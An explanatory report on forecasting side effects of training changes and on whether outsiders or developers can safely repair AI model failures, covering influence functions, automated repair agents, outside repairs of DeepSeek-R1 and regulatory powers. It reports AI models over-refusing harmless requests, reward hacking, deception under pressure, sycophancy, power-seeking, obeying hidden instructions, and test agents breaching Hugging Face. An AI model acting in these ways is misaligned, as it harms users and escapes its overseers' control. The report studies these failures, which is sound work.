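Here *q* is a question together with the answer whose origin someone wants to trace, and *gq* and *gz* are the gradients of the loss on *q* and *z*. The dot product of these gradients also estimates the side effect of a training step. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves when the weights move. Where it curves sharply, moving a weight quickly raises the loss on the other examples, so removing *z* moves that weight less.

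Suppose *gq* is (2, 1), *gz* is (3, 4), and *H* has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the second weight as along the first. Then *H⁻¹ gz* is (3, 1), and its dot product with *gq* is 6 + 1 = 7. With 1,000 training examples, removing *z* raises the loss on *q* by about 0.007. A positive number means *z* helped the model produce the answer.

For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports doing this for models with up to 52 billion weights. But *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the method performed poorly on various tasks, and suggests that earlier successes came more from the choice of cases than from accurate calculation. *Under the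 Influence* (2026) warns that an example may score highly because of some other feature it shares with the question. For instance, an example about goblins might score highly because it and the question are both playful.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change, whereas a repair may remove thousands of examples at once. Datamodels address larger changes by learning to predict a model's loss from the set of examples used to train it. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, use the usual simple form, in which each example *i* in the training set *D* adds a fixed amount *τi* to the loss on a test case:

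*predicted loss = sum of τi over all i in D*

If three batches of data have values of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the predicted loss is their sum, 0.6. Without the third batch, it is 0.8. To check such predictions, researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and score how closely the ranking of the predicted losses matches the ranking of the real ones, with 1 as a perfect score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, Khaddaj and colleagues obtained a best score of about 0.21, partly because training results vary by chance.

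A datamodel adds a fixed amount for each training example, so it also fails when data act in combination, as they did in the update that made GPT‑4o flatter users. Like influence functions, it covers only the behaviours that someone has chosen as test cases. Both methods require the training data. Influence functions also require the model's weights, and datamodels require many retrained models.

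### Reading the model's reaction to the data

A model's internal activations may reveal an effect that the text does not. One approach uses persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery. Researchers find one in the same way as a steering direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to screen data with such a direction *v*. For each training example, software calculates

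*shift = (a_data − a_model) · v*

where *a_data* holds the activations on the training example and *a_model* the activations that the unchanged model would normally produce. A large shift means that the example pulls the model towards the trait. This can flag examples that a filter reading only the text would pass, but the developer must already have a direction for the trait that will change.

Wang, Xu and colleagues predict the effect of training without such a direction. They run the candidate data through the original model and average the activations of the last token of each example. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the activations while the model answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the data may change them in the same way. They tried this on Qwen3-14B with datasets that produced preferences through subliminal learning. The table gives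 the share of answers that named the favoured thing.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and an AI model reading the data had found nothing in any of these datasets. Predictions from the activations were roughly right for pandas and the United Kingdom, but missed most of the change for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The method took about a fifth as long as fine-tuning Qwen3-14B. A developer who can fine-tune such a model in 42 minutes might prefer to do that and measure the actual change.

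Activations could be more useful for checking the model that writes the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's activations carried the trait. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the trait. A developer could use this to clean model-written data, but would need the teacher's weights and need to know which trait to remove.

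### Trying the change on a smaller model

A pilot run tests a change on a small model before the large one is trained. Khaddaj and colleagues tested how far the small model's results can be trusted. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten training sets and compared how well each model predicted six kinds of text. When a change of training set made the largest model better or worse, it usually did the same to a model trained with 175 times less computing. This sometimes held even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. With 370 times less computing, the small model's changes matched the largest model's poorly on two sets of factual questions.

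Pilot runs can also be short. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) use a description of the data and measurements from a brief trial run to predict how well the finished model will perform. They tested this on more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model with 7 billion weights. Both studies concern the skills that training is meant to improve, not side effects on a model's conduct.

The best evidence on side effects comes from Ye and colleagues' transfer tests. For 82 per cent of the datasets, an effect found in a model with 1.7 billion weights also appeared in one with 14 billion. But the effects that the auditors found hardest to predict, which are the ones for which a developer most needs a pilot run, carried over less often. A single pilot run that shows no side effect is also weak evidence of safety, since a third of the datasets in the later check did not reproduce their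 effect even in the same model.

A pilot model can also lack the training history that causes the effect. Hahm and colleagues found that rubber-duck science led models to advise against human friendships only if the models had been trained on documents linking the two. A smaller model trained without those documents would have looked safe. A checkpoint of the actual model is a better test subject, but usually only the developer has one.

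### Which side effects people can foresee now

The effects of a training change are easiest to predict when the data visibly contain misconduct. An AI model given the data and results from earlier training runs can rank datasets by risk clearly better than chance. An outsider with the data could do this as well as the developer, even without the weights. However, most commercial developers do not publish their training data, and the published forecasts cover only small supervised fine-tuning runs, not reinforcement learning.

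It is harder, but still possible, to predict changes in a known trait. Someone who suspects that a dataset encourages flattery can screen it with a persona vector, which requires the model's weights, or run a pilot on a smaller model, which requires knowing enough of the training recipe. In such cases, a good idea of what to look for helps more than a forecasting tool. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, expected the side effect of warmer answers and needed only one fine-tuning run per model to check for it.

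Effects that depend on a model's history are the hardest to predict. A developer needs to know which model wrote the training data, and how it relates to the model being trained, to suspect subliminal learning, and needs to know what the model read during pretraining to suspect a behavioural coupling. Even a developer that has these records would not know from them which traits to test for. Nobody has shown a method that reliably predicts such an effect without a list of candidates, so for now the developer has to train a copy of the actual model and compare it broadly with the old one.

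## Does safe repair need knowledge that only the developer has?

If a hidden side effect appears only when someone trains a copy of the actual model and compares it with the old one, the company that owns the model seems to be the only one that can repair it safely. The argument for this has four premises:

1. People with limited access to a model can often diagnose its failures.
2. Nobody can repair a model safely without knowing what else the repair will change.
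3. What else a repair changes depends on the model's training.
4. Only the developer knows that training.

The conclusion that only the developer can repair the model safely follows from the last three premises. The premise about diagnosis is there only to contrast diagnosis with repair.

### Diagnosis with limited access

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list every topic a model refuses to discuss, without any information about its training. Their program writes the opening of the model's answer, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It then asks the model for help with each topic on the list, keeps those the model refuses at least half the time, and uses them to search for more.

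Tulu 3 is an open model with published safety training data, so the program's findings could be checked against that data. The program found 83 per cent of the 36 topics in it, and asking the model found 77 per cent. On a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, only the program found the refusals about politically sensitive subjects. The program could also run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, because Anthropic let users write the start of that model's answers.

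One objection is that such a list shows when a model refuses but not what in its training made it refuse. On this view, diagnosis is no easier for outsiders than repair, because tracing a failure to its origin takes the same records as removing that origin. The goblin investigation supports the objection, since outsiders could count mentions of goblins but only OpenAI could connect them to a reward signal.

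Outsiders can sometimes get around this if the developer has published the model at two points in its training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a smaller model before and after DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1. The model was less safe after this training in every test. The comparison is equivalent to the retraining test with one stage left out, but it needed no new training because DeepSeek had already done it. It identifies the stage responsible but not which examples in that stage were responsible.

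The inference is weaker if the two models differ in more than one stage. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. V3 had its own post-training, so the paper says only that the difference raises questions about reasoning training.

Outsiders may not know which piece of software causes a failure in a closed product. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on political topics, while the model's weights also carry some of the censorship. Anyone can download the weights and see which refusals remain without the filters, but outsiders can't do this with a model whose weights are secret.

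The objection is therefore right about origins, but not every repair has to remove the origin. Someone who fine-tunes a model to drop a habit needs examples of the habit but doesn't need to know its cause. Wang and colleagues reversed much of the damage from training on insecure code by fine-tuning on correct health advice. Diagnosing the trigger may be enough to repair the finished model, but repairing the training process requires diagnosing the origin, and both the repair and the diagnosis require the records.

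### Knowing what else will change

If the second premise requires foresight, nobody can repair a model safely. In Ye and colleagues' prediction test, researchers scored 63 per cent and the best AI model scored 86 per cent. OpenAI did not foresee how its own update would change GPT‑4o.

The premise is more plausible in a weaker form, which requires only that someone find out what else has changed before users receive the repaired model. Testing can do this without any prediction, but choosing the tests is difficult.

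The draft paper *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) shows that an edit can have side effects unrelated to its target. Many "uncensored" open models are made by removing the internal direction associated with refusing, an edit its promoters call surgical. The paper tested edited and original models on a series of bets unrelated to refusal. The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions. The edited models bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma family and 7.4 points in the Qwen family. Testers who measured only refusals would have missed this change.

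### What the training history adds

The third premise is true. The same edit made the Gemma model less confident in its bets and the Qwen model more confident, so its effect depended on the model. Hahm and colleagues' experiment with planted hidden links shows this more directly, because two models that behaved alike reacted differently to the same fine-tuning.

However, a repairer doesn't need to know the history for this reason alone. Training leaves its effects in the weights, and the result of further training depends on those weights, the new data *D*, the settings *s* and chance *ε*:

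*θ′ = F(θ, D, s, ε)*

The model's history doesn't appear in the formula because it affects the outcome only through the weights, *θ*. If two companies produced exactly the same weights in different ways, the same repair would have the same range of effects on both models. Someone who has the weights can therefore make the repair and measure the result without knowing how the developer produced those weights.

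The history is still useful for deciding what to measure. For example, records of the Ducky documents would have given a tester a reason to ask about friendship. The history is essential when the repair changes it, such as by removing documents from pretraining.

### Four parts of pipeline knowledge

The phrase "how the developer trained the model" covers records, practical judgement, the means to retrain and test, and memory of past attempts. A developer can hand over some of these more easily than others.

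A developer's records include the training data, reward signals, settings and logs. The developer can share copies of them, as the Allen Institute does when it publishes its models. The obstacles to sharing them are commercial and legal. Rager and colleagues note that training data is a competitive asset and that exposing it can have legal consequences.

Practical judgement is a sense of which settings and mixtures of data are likely to work. The Allen Institute's researchers had complete records of their own work and still had to try four learning rates, so the records alone didn't give them this judgement. Experienced staff can teach some of it or take it to another employer. Extensive trial and error can replace part of it.

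Retraining and testing a model requires its weights, saved checkpoints, training code, chips and test sets. A developer can lend all of these, and anyone can rent enough chips for a small fine-tuning run, but only a few companies can afford to pretrain a leading model.

Some durable repairs may need changes during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents the filtering of pretraining data as a safeguard that resists later tampering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Removing knowledge after pretraining was easier to undo. Outsiders can run such experiments on small models, but they can't repeat the pretraining of a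 large commercial one.

Memory of past attempts covers the changes a developer has tried and what those changes broke. Some of this information is in written logs, which are easy to copy. Some is known only to staff, such as the reason for an odd instruction in a system prompt. Some is not known to anyone, as when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround without knowing that it had been hiding a second bug.

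### Ten failures repaired by automated search

The main evidence against the fourth premise comes from August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, set AI agents to repair small open models. Most of these models come without their training data, so the agents had the weights but few of the developers' records. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time:

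1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of methods.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in writing before training.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
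5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. The cycle then began again, for up to 48 hours.

The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, each with a perfect score of 1. For every benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. This is the removal measure, with the distance from a perfect score as the failure rate. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80, 50 and 10 per cent of three gaps, the ordinary average is 47 per cent but the geometric mean is 34 per cent. The combined score is zero if a method fails to improve any one benchmark.

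| Failure | Model | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Seeking power | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Claims that a source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
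| Hiding uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The agents' best methods also worked beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden, and the model repaired with the top method beat the original on it in all ten cases. The repaired models also did better on almost every test with Petri, a tool in which an AI agent invents scenarios and questions a model over several turns. The methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

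Using several benchmarks mattered. In a separate experiment on disguised harmful requests, three teams of agents each optimised for a single benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 repair proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per proposal. The proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

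Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure is the average of the best methods from several runs of their search, while the humans' figure is the average of six proposals. The best human proposal was much closer to the agents' results, since Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of it.

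The comparison also favours the agents because the humans submitted their ideas without testing them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. This selection inflates the agents' score because some methods do well partly by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

For repairs like these, written records seem to be a more useful part of pipeline knowledge than experienced judgement. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human proposal did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point, so experienced judgement added little once the agents could test many ideas quickly. When the researchers stopped the agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. That was a single run, and results varied by more than this between repeated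 runs, so the effect is uncertain.

People still had to choose the benchmarks. The agents had the names of the tests and a definition of each failure before they started.

### What the study did not measure

A method failed the study's capability check only if a model's score on one of three tests (general knowledge, school mathematics and following exact instructions) dropped so far that the 95 per cent confidence intervals before and after did not overlap. This rule is lenient for small tests. With 200 prompts and a score of 70 per cent, the interval extends about 6 points either way, so the check detects only drops of about 13 points or more. Detecting a 3-point drop under this rule would take roughly 3,600 prompts.

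The repaired models followed instructions less well for all ten failures. For five of the failures, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, just small enough to pass the capability check. If these changes were independent noise, all ten scores would drop only about once in 1,000 times. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

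A commercial developer would probably reject a repair that made its model follow instructions 10 points less often, so the study gives weak evidence of preservation. On the other three measures of a safe repair, it gives good evidence of removal and generalisation but none of durability, because the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic adds that the failures were narrow compared with those in real products, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The researchers also chose each model because it had plenty of room for improvement.

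Two larger runs tested whether repairing one failure makes another worse. For a week, twelve agents worked on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, with ten safety problems scored together. Of 340 attempts on the smaller model, 116 improved all ten problems, and only two made any significantly worse. Repairs more often made the model refuse too many harmless requests, as in 69 of the 73 attempts that the checks rejected. The highest-scoring attempt, which was rejected, closed 48 per cent of the gap by the researchers' joint measure, while the best one that passed closed 22 per cent. Without a check on refusals, the agents would have chosen a model that was safer mainly because it was less helpful.

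The researchers also let a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This suggests that an agent can replace much of the practical judgement in Anthropic's usual process for these ten failures. But the agent contributed only the training data, while Anthropic supplied the checkpoint and a fixed training procedure, neither of which outsiders have.

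### A repair that starts from one example

Safe repair does not always need a developer's list of benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses what the failure has in common with similar cases, writes new prompts to test each guess, and pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks like it. It then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these prompts and ordinary ones, changing the mixture and the settings after each attempt. The aim is to bring the failure rate below 5 per cent while losing no more than 1 per cent on capability tests and causing as few needless refusals as possible.

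Outsiders need the ordinary prompts because they don't have the data that shaped the model's other behaviour. The researchers took prompts from a public collection and had the unrepaired model answer them. Training on those answers pulls the model back towards its old behaviour on everything the prompts cover. This replaces part of the developer's records, but it can't protect behaviour that the public prompts don't bring out.

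On an outside test of sycophancy, the method cut Qwen-2.5-7B's failures from 68 to 42 per cent, while the model's score on a test of broad knowledge stayed about the same (52.9 per cent before and 52.4 after). The improvement was larger on the agent's own test prompts, so part of it did not carry over to the outside test.

Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair. When the researchers reused the settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen, Llama's score on the knowledge test fell from 46 to 12 per cent. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85 per cent of the training to ordinary data, but that left little for the repair, and the rate of sycophancy fell by only a little more than 2 points. The effects depended on the model's history, as stated in the third premise, but the agent discovered this through trial runs, without any records of Llama's training.

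For models like Llama, the researchers recommend a different solution, which is to mix the safety examples into the general post-training data instead of adding them to a finished model. Only someone who can repeat the post-training can do this, which supports a limited version of the argument that safe repair needs the developer.

### Outside repairs of DeepSeek-R1

Companies and academics have also repaired large models they did not train. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and the model soon became known for refusing political questions and answering dangerous ones. Several groups tried to change these behaviors.

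According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity, an American search company, tried to fix the refusals by identifying about 300 censored topics and retraining the model with 40,000 prompts about them. The model card for the retrained version, *R1 1776*, reports that it matched the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning, and that the repair did not affect its core reasoning.

Other outsiders then found two problems. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, which describes a rival repair, reports a "significant regression" in Perplexity's model on mathematics problems in Chinese. Rager and colleagues examined a smaller version, with 70 billion weights, that Perplexity had tested with a fixed set of questions and found free of political censorship. When they compressed its weights to save memory, as many people do to run a large model on cheaper hardware, the model refused political topics again.

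Microsoft trained its own version on 110,000 public examples of safe behaviour and about 350,000 of its own examples in many languages. Microsoft reported that its model answered 99.3 per cent of previously blocked questions, the same share as Perplexity's, and gave more relevant answers. It also reported that the model reasoned about as well as R1 and gave less harmful output than either R1 or Perplexity's model. Microsoft ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the comparison.

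In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) addressed the opposite fault, R1's tendency to help with harmful requests. They fine-tuned five smaller models from the R1 family on 15,000 examples in which R1 reasoned and then refused. The models then refused far more harmful requests. The table gives their average score on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, and the share of 250 harmless prompts that they answered fully.

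| Size in billions of weights | Average score before | Average score after | Harmless prompts answered before | Harmless prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 90.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 90.8% | 56.8% |
| 14 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 94.0% | 74.8% |
| 32 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 94.0% | 79.2% |

The average scores hardly moved, but the 7-billion-weight model stopped giving full answers to about nine in ten of the harmless prompts it had answered before. The paper describes this as a slight increase in refusals. All 15,000 examples ended in a refusal, so the models had no practice in telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Harmless examples like those A3 generates would probably have helped, while records of DeepSeek's training would not have.

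Such repairs can also weaken a model's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made reasoning models less accurate. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attribute their better result to using examples written by R1, which resembled the models' existing style of reasoning.

In these cases the outsiders removed most of the target failure, but side effects appeared in areas they had not checked or in results they had given little weight. Developers have made the same mistake with their own models. No published study has compared a developer's and an outsider's repairs of the same fault in the same model, so nobody knows how much safer the developer's repair would be.

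### What each repair takes

The developer's advantage depends on the type of repair. The table lists what each type requires and the side effects that researchers and companies have found.

| Repair | What it takes | Side effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | An earlier version, and control of the copies in use | Users lose the newer version's improvements |
| Changed system prompt | Control of the prompt | Often smaller than those of training, and they end when the prompt does |
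| Filter outside the model | Access to what goes in and out | The model stays the same, but the filter may block harmless requests |
| Steering activations | The weights, while the model runs | Common but modest, in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs that Ong and colleagues tested |
| Editing weights | The weights, and a way of choosing which to change | From 0.4 points of accuracy after 10,000 edits with MEMIT to 7 or 12 points on unrelated bets after removing refusal |
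| Further fine-tuning | The weights, good examples, and examples of what to protect | From almost none to a loss of 15 to 80 points on harmless prompts in RealSafe-R1 |
| Repeating post-training without the cause | Records, an earlier checkpoint, training code and many chips | Hard to separate from other changes; Claude Opus 4.8 became more honest but worse at business |
| Repeating pretraining with different data | All of these, and weeks or months of computing | Possibly large, because the result is a new model |

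Side effects do not grow steadily with the knowledge a repair requires. Rollback needs no understanding of the cause and has the most predictable result, while fine-tuning needs only the weights and some examples and can do a great deal of damage. The developer has the strongest position in the last two repairs, which can remove a cause instead of covering it up and so may last longer.

Developers can also make outside repairs harder. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) describes how anyone with a model's weights can remove a particular behaviour, and discusses a defence in which training spreads the behaviour across many components. This defence is meant to stop people from removing safety features, but the same technique would make a fault harder for outsiders to remove.

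### The version of the argument that survives

The original argument fails because safe repair doesn't require foresight, and because a model's history affects a repair only through the weights, which outsiders can also hold. The automated agents, A3, and the companies that repaired R1 all reduced failures without the developer's full records. When their repairs caused damage, they or other outsiders could measure it.

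For a model with secret weights, the developer's main advantage is access. An outsider who could fine-tune a copy and compare it with the original could do much of what the developer does. Without that access, the outsider can usually change only the prompt or the software around the model, however good the diagnosis is.

The argument that safe repair needs the developer's knowledge is strongest for repairs that remove the origin of a failure. Finding the responsible reward signal or batch of data requires training records, and retraining without it requires a checkpoint and the original training procedure. A developer could share all of these for a post-training repair, but almost no outsider could repeat the pretraining of a leading model, even with complete records.

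The developer also has an advantage in deciding what to test, because its staff know what earlier changes broke and can see how people use the product. But this advantage is limited. OpenAI did not test its GPT‑4o update for flattery, and outsiders found the regression in Perplexity's repair. The automated study doesn't show how large the advantage is, because its researchers chose the failures and the checks in advance.

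A safe repair therefore seems to require the actual model, the means to change it, and tests broad enough to catch unexpected damage. The developer starts with the first two and is usually better placed to choose the tests, but it can share all three. An outsider can't safely change the weights of a closed model without the developer's cooperation. With that cooperation, an outsider can probably repair well-understood failures if someone also checks for side effects that the benchmarks don't cover.

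## What an outside body can decide without designing the repair

An outside body can decide whether a failure in a closed model needs a repair and whether the repaired model is good enough for users, even though it needs the developer's cooperation to make the repair.

### From knowing how to repair to having the last word

The developer's knowledge of its model is not enough to justify giving it the final say over a repair. Judging a repair can take less knowledge than designing one. An inspector who could not design a bridge can close one with a cracked girder, and Microsoft found the regression in Perplexity's version of R1 without having made the repair. The case for giving the developer the final say also depends on two other assumptions: that the developer will use its knowledge for the people the model affects, even when a good repair costs more than a poor one, and that an outside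 body's mistakes would do more harm than the developer's mistakes would if nobody could overrule the developer.

Knowing how a model was trained also can't settle what counts as a failure. DeepSeek's R1 refused political questions, and Perplexity treated the refusals as a fault. Complete training records might show why R1 refused those questions, but not whether it should answer them.

The case for letting the developer design the repair is mainly practical. OpenAI began to correct GPT‑4o's flattery on the night it recognised the problem. A public body would first have had to learn of the problem, collect evidence and hear the company's side. A body that dictates the details of a repair can also get them wrong, and the developer could then blame the body for the result.

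One argument against giving the developer final authority over repairs is that it would judge its own work, as OpenAI did when it released the GPT‑4o update despite its testers' doubts. Commercial interests also favour the cheapest repair, such as an added instruction in the system prompt. Final authority would also give a company lasting power over what an assistant with hundreds of millions of users will and won't say.

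The need for speed is a good reason to let the developer act first, but an outside body can still review the decision afterwards. Outside bodies might botch a repair, which is a reason not to let them design one. Neither concern applies to a body that only decides whether a model stays in use and what a repair must achieve.

### Four powers and what they require

| Power | What the body must know | How a bad decision could do harm |
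|---|---|---|
| Ordering withdrawal or rollback | How common and how serious the failure is, and how the earlier version behaves | Users lose improvements, and an older fault may return |
| Demanding evidence on side effects | Which results would reveal a regression, and how to check that they are genuine | The work delays an urgent repair, or the developer stops looking for effects it would have to report |
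| Setting acceptance tests | Which behaviours matter, and what failure rate is tolerable | The developer trains the model to pass the tests, or a one-sided test encourages a new fault |
| Refusing a proposed repair | Whether the repaired model is worse than the one it would replace | The known failure stays in use |

An outside body can order a rollback without knowing what caused a failure, but it needs to compare the failures of the old and new versions. Suppose an updated chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3 of every 100,000 answers about medicines, and the old version did so in 1. With 10 million such answers a day, rollback would prevent 200 dangerous answers daily. But if the update also cut missed drug interactions from 5 to 1 in 100,000, rollback would bring back 400 of them a day, so a body that looked only at the new failure would make things worse by ordering it.

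To demand evidence, an outside body needs to know what a regression looks like in the results. It should ask for the result on each test case from the old model, a second run of the old model, and the repaired model. It can read these results without the model's weights, but it needs some way to rerun a sample of the tests.

Acceptance tests need a number as well as a subject. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

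*p ≈ 3/n*

A model with no failures in 300 trials could still fail about 1 per cent of the time. At a million such tasks a day, that is 10,000 failures. An outside body that wants to rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 has to require about 30,000 trials without a failure, regardless of who trained the model or how. It also has to keep some tests secret, because models that agents repaired for a single benchmark improved little elsewhere. It has to test harmless requests too, or it would approve a model like the smaller RealSafe‑R1 versions, which stopped answering most of them.

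Refusing a repair makes sense only if there is an acceptable alternative. If the current model is dangerous and the proposed repair is poor, the outside body has to withdraw the model as well as refuse the repair, or the model will stay in use.

### Aircraft

Civil aviation divides these tasks. After an accident, a public authority investigates the causes, the manufacturer designs a remedy, and a regulator decides whether the aircraft may fly with it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and recommends changes, but the power to order them belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

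Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the March crash, on evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly. Ethiopia's investigators did not publish their final report on the second crash until December 2022.

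Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it was triggered. In June 2019 FAA pilots found another fault while testing in a simulator, and Boeing had to make further changes. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, without having designed any of the repair.

The same case shows how such a regulator can fail. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, although it had estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software when the aircraft was first approved. An outside body that demands evidence from a manufacturer therefore needs an independent way to check it.

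### Medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve some changes to AI software before anyone makes them. Its guidance of December 2024 sets out what the manufacturer should put in a "predetermined change control plan":

- a description of the planned modifications, such as retraining a program that detects strokes on scans from a new type of scanner
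- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification and of how the modifications affect one another

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer should not release it. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

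The FDA judges the purpose, tests and limits in a manufacturer's update plan, and leaves the retraining to the manufacturer. The manufacturer runs the tests, but it can't lower the standard after seeing the results. This kind of plan suits a device with one intended use. A chatbot has so many uses that no plan could list everything an update might make worse, so a regulator would also need an open-ended comparison of the old and new versions.

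### General-purpose models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For these evaluations, it can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

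Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer before the Commission makes a request, and the Commission can make the measures the developer offers legally binding.

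These provisions give the Commission power over withdrawal and evidence, and it could write acceptance tests into a binding commitment. They don't give it a general power to approve updates before release, so it can refuse a repair only by rejecting a developer's offer or restricting the model. In most cases the developer proposes the repair, as in aviation. A good evaluation under Article 92 still takes technical skill, and a mistaken recall would take a model away from many people and businesses at once.

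The Act's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer must send a first report within 2 days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death. The report should include a root cause analysis and what the developer has done or plans to do in response. The incident provisions don't require a before-and-after comparison of the model's other behaviour, so the AI Office would have to request that separately.

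### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed that it had contained the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face did not have to find the cause to contain the attack, just as grounding the 737 MAX did not depend on finding the cause.

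OpenAI then invited in two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's offices, where they worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

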